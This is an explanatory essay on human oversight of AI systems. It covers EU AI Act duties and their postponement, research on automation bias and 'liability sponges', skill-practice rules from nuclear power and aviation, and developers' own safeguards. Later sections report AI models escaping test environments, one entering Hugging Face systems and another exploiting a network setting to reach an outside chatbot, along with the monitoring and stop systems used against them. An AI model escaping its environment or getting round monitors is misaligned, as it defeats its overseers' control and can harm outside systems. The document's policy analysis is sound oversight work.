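The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, distinguishes providers, which develop an AI system and put it on the market, from deployers, which use it in their work. An AI developer that runs its own coding agent is both a provider and a deployer.

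Article 14 requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or score borrowers, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer.

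Under Article 26, deployers of these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It doesn't set a qualification, a number of staff or a minimum time for each decision. Gan and Gan point out that the Act doesn't specify how people stay competent when AI does the routine work, or how to verify that they could manage without an automated component.

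Neither article generally requires a person to approve each output, so one overseer could be responsible for thousands of decisions. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list. In most cases, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Article 4 is much broader, because it covers the staff of every provider and deployer, whatever the risk. It originally required companies to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, and its preamble explains that so strict a duty didn't suit every company and burdened smaller ones. Companies now have to take measures that support the development of AI literacy, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that the law expects no specific level. General literacy of this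 kind would not teach an engineer to spot code that leaks conversations between accounts.

### Which duties apply now

The July amendment also postponed the rules on high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards that companies need for compliance were late. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include Articles 14 and 26. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives the new dates.

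| Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4: support staff's AI literacy | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Now |
| Article 14: design for human oversight | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products |
| Article 26: assign competent overseers | Deployers of high-risk systems | The same dates |

In December 2026, the Act does not yet require anyone to assign people to oversee a high-risk system. Even after 2027, it will probably not require a person to review the export fix, since maintaining a chat service is not a high-risk use. Some of a developer's other agents may fall outside the Act. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act still exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Lawyers could disagree about whether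 an agent that helps build the next commercial model has research as its sole purpose.

Other rules already bind the largest developers. Since August 2025 the Act has required companies with the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires model builders to disclose how they manage risk, according to CIO Dive. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets both sets of rules, and covers its released models and, in some cases, models in internal use that might circumvent oversight. These duties create work in testing, auditing and investigation, but they don't require people to do it.

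### Whether people can do what the rules demand

Ben Green's 2022 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. People follow bad advice, override good advice and struggle to tell the two apart. Requiring oversight can make matters worse, because it reassures the public about a faulty algorithm and lets the agency and the vendor blame whoever was supposed to catch the error. Green proposes requiring agencies to produce evidence that the planned oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and then to submit that evidence to public review.

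Research on automation bias supports Green. Gan and Gan cite a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that even experts miss problems an automated aid fails to flag. Training and instructions had not prevented this. Designing a system to keep overseers aware of the bias, as Article 14 requires, may therefore achieve little. Green's evidence applies less directly to code review, because a reviewer can run the code, while an official who decides on bail never learns what would have happened under a different decision. It applies more directly to live monitoring, where there is little time to test a suspicion.

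Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, bring the criticism up to date for AI agents. Their report for the research institute Data & Society draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. They argue that effective oversight has four conditions, which the team responsible for the export button would have to meet as follows:

- Knowledge: the reviewer understands how the agent tends to fail and which customers may see which conversations.
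- Observation: the reviewer can see what the agent did and assumed, as well as the finished code.
- Control: the team can limit what the agent does, for example by keeping it away from live customer data.
- Intervention: somebody can pause the agent or reverse the change before it does harm.

Intervention depends on the other three, because a stop button is useless to someone who can't tell when to press it. Passi and Singh find that companies concentrate on intervention anyway, because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of an agent's work. Users who get the prompt but don't know enough to judge when to intervene become "liability sponges", blamed for failures they had no real chance of preventing.

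In one of their examples, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to work out which two American presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. A person reading 240 words a minute would need about half an hour to read those messages. If a company ran 100 such tasks a day, checking them all would take about 50 hours of reading each day.

Checking only an agent's answer can miss errors in its method. In the laboratory, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across flies. Instead it used one fly to represent the whole group, and the result passed the automatic test because that fly happened to be typical. The lead researcher called it "numerically right but methodologically wrong". He spotted the error because he knew how his field does the calculation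 and could see the agent's working.

The fieldwork covers one laboratory, whose team was testing agents rather than relying on them, so it shows how oversight fails but not how often. Passi and Singh also conclude that human oversight will always be necessary because agents will always fail sometimes. That doesn't follow, since failure is a reason to have some overseer, which might be another model. Their practical advice is more persuasive. They want builders to make agents' work easier to inspect, and deployers to give overseers time, training and authority. An AI developer that uses its own agents is builder, deployer and the reviewer's employer, so it has less excuse than most companies for not doing these things.

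### Defining the overseer's job

Gaube and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for harm they cannot prevent, and that overseers can introduce errors. They argue that a company should define the job properly by naming the overseers and training them for a specific task, and should judge the arrangement by whether harm becomes rarer or less severe.

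They distinguish three increasingly demanding levels of success. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits, which requires an up-to-date understanding of the situation. Error detection requires the person to recognise a bad output and decide whether to override it. In synergy, the person corrects the system's mistakes and leaves its good work alone, so the two together may do better than either could separately.

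Gaube and colleagues also divide the competences among several people. In their example of AI that looks for bleeding in brain scans, a radiologist uses the tool, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer watches for a gradual decline in the system's performance. A developer could similarly have one engineer review the export fix, a more experienced one audit a sample of accepted changes, and a third track error rates across all the agents, so that nobody would need all the skills that the six oversight tasks require.

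This answers the complaint that laws leave the overseer's role vague, and judging oversight by its results is close to what Green asked for. Gaube and colleagues offer a framework and a template for documenting it, but no evidence that organisations using it have fewer failures. They also leave open what to do when effective human oversight is impossible. Gan and Gan add that such frameworks assume overseers will keep their ability over time.

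### Rules that require practice

Regulators of nuclear power and aviation don't assume that people will keep their skills. Gan and Gan describe the American rules for reactor operators, who must perform an operator's duties for at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Operators also take an operating test every year and practise specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary.

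If a developer adopted the lower minimum of 56 hours a quarter for reviewing code without an automated checker, each reviewer would spend a little over four hours a week on it, or about 11% of a full-time job. For a team of 20 reviewers, that equals the working time of about two full-time people. In Gan and Gan's simulation, the organisation with the strongest checker kept no routine practice, so a rule like this would change what such a company does.

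However, hours of practice alone might not preserve much skill. If a reviewer checks two changes an hour and one change in 100 contains a serious fault, 56 hours of practice would include about one serious fault. The team would have to plant more for reviewers to find, much as reactor operators rehearse emergencies.

Under a simpler rule, American airline pilots can't fly passengers unless they have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. This ensures recent experience of two critical parts of a flight, but it doesn't measure how much of each flight the pilot flew by hand. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration, concerned that pilots were losing manual skills, encouraged airlines to include more manual flying in normal operations. Three years later, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the agency was poorly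 equipped to determine how often pilots flew manually. A software company would have the same problem if it told its reviewers to stay in practice but kept no record of their unaided reviews.

### The rules developers set for themselves

Developers also write their own rules. OpenAI tightened its rules after one of its research models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and entered the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI has delayed GPT-6.1 Astra and other models that were not yet ready to meet its standards.

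OpenAI also wants safety documentation before any major reinforcement learning run continues, ideally a safety case, which is a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard. If a safety case relies on people to catch what the monitors miss, it should include evidence that they can. Gan and Gan make the same point about any plan for human checking, because including reviewers in a process diagram doesn't establish what they would notice.

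An incident in September shows the human role in these procedures. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that an agent in training exploited a network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, much faster than before. The system can't shorten the time people take to decide. In September, more than two hours passed between the start of the human check and the end of the job. For models that reach the internet, the system no longer waits for that decision and instead pauses the work automatically and alerts security staff.

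Under OpenAI's rules, machines therefore do the constant monitoring and trigger some of the emergency stops, while people investigate and decide whether a model moves to the next stage. One reason OpenAI gives for strict controls is that agents take huge numbers of actions during training that nobody reviews individually. The arrangement needs a few people with good judgement and real authority rather than a large staff of monitors.

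A company can also relax its own rules, though that may become harder for OpenAI. EconoTimes reports that California sued the company in November over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped from test environments. The state is asking a court to order safeguards.

### Skill or only a signature

A law that requires human approval without testing the approver can encourage a company to buy the cheapest approval available. In the earlier example, a human reviewer working after an independent model stopped 0.7 faulty changes in every 100 changes reviewed. If each faulty change does $2,000 of damage, that review prevents $14 of damage per change but costs $50, so the company wouldn't choose to pay for it. If a law required a person to approve every change, the company could comply with a 30-second glance, which costs less than $1 at $100 an hour and leaves the same record as a careful half-hour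 review.

Liability could change that calculation, because the careful review pays for itself once the company bears more than about $7,100 for each faulty change. But a liable company will buy whichever check prevents the most damage for its money, which could be a second model. Liability therefore protects demand for human skill only where people catch faults that affordable models miss.

Practice requirements and tests protect skill more directly, because a company can't meet them by having someone glance at an agent's work. They are also the rules most likely to preserve skills that no longer matter, if regulators keep testing people on faults that models find reliably. A sensible test for reviewers would focus on faults that automated checkers miss, and would change as the checkers improve.

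Of the six oversight tasks, existing rules create the most demand for designing tests and audits, because developers need evidence for regulators and for their own reviews. Incident reports and investigations also create demand for diagnosis. For live monitoring and review, the AI Act will require high-risk systems to have overseers who can stop them or override their output, but it won't require those overseers to look at everything. A small correction needs no legal approval, but a retrained model may need a safety review before release, which keeps someone answerable for the decision.

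The EU AI Act classifies systems as high-risk largely by the purpose their provider intends for them. An engineer who extends an agent from sorting customer complaints to sorting job applicants could therefore bring it under Articles 14 and 26 when they take effect. People who specify what agents should do will need to know enough law to recognise when a new instruction changes the company's duties.
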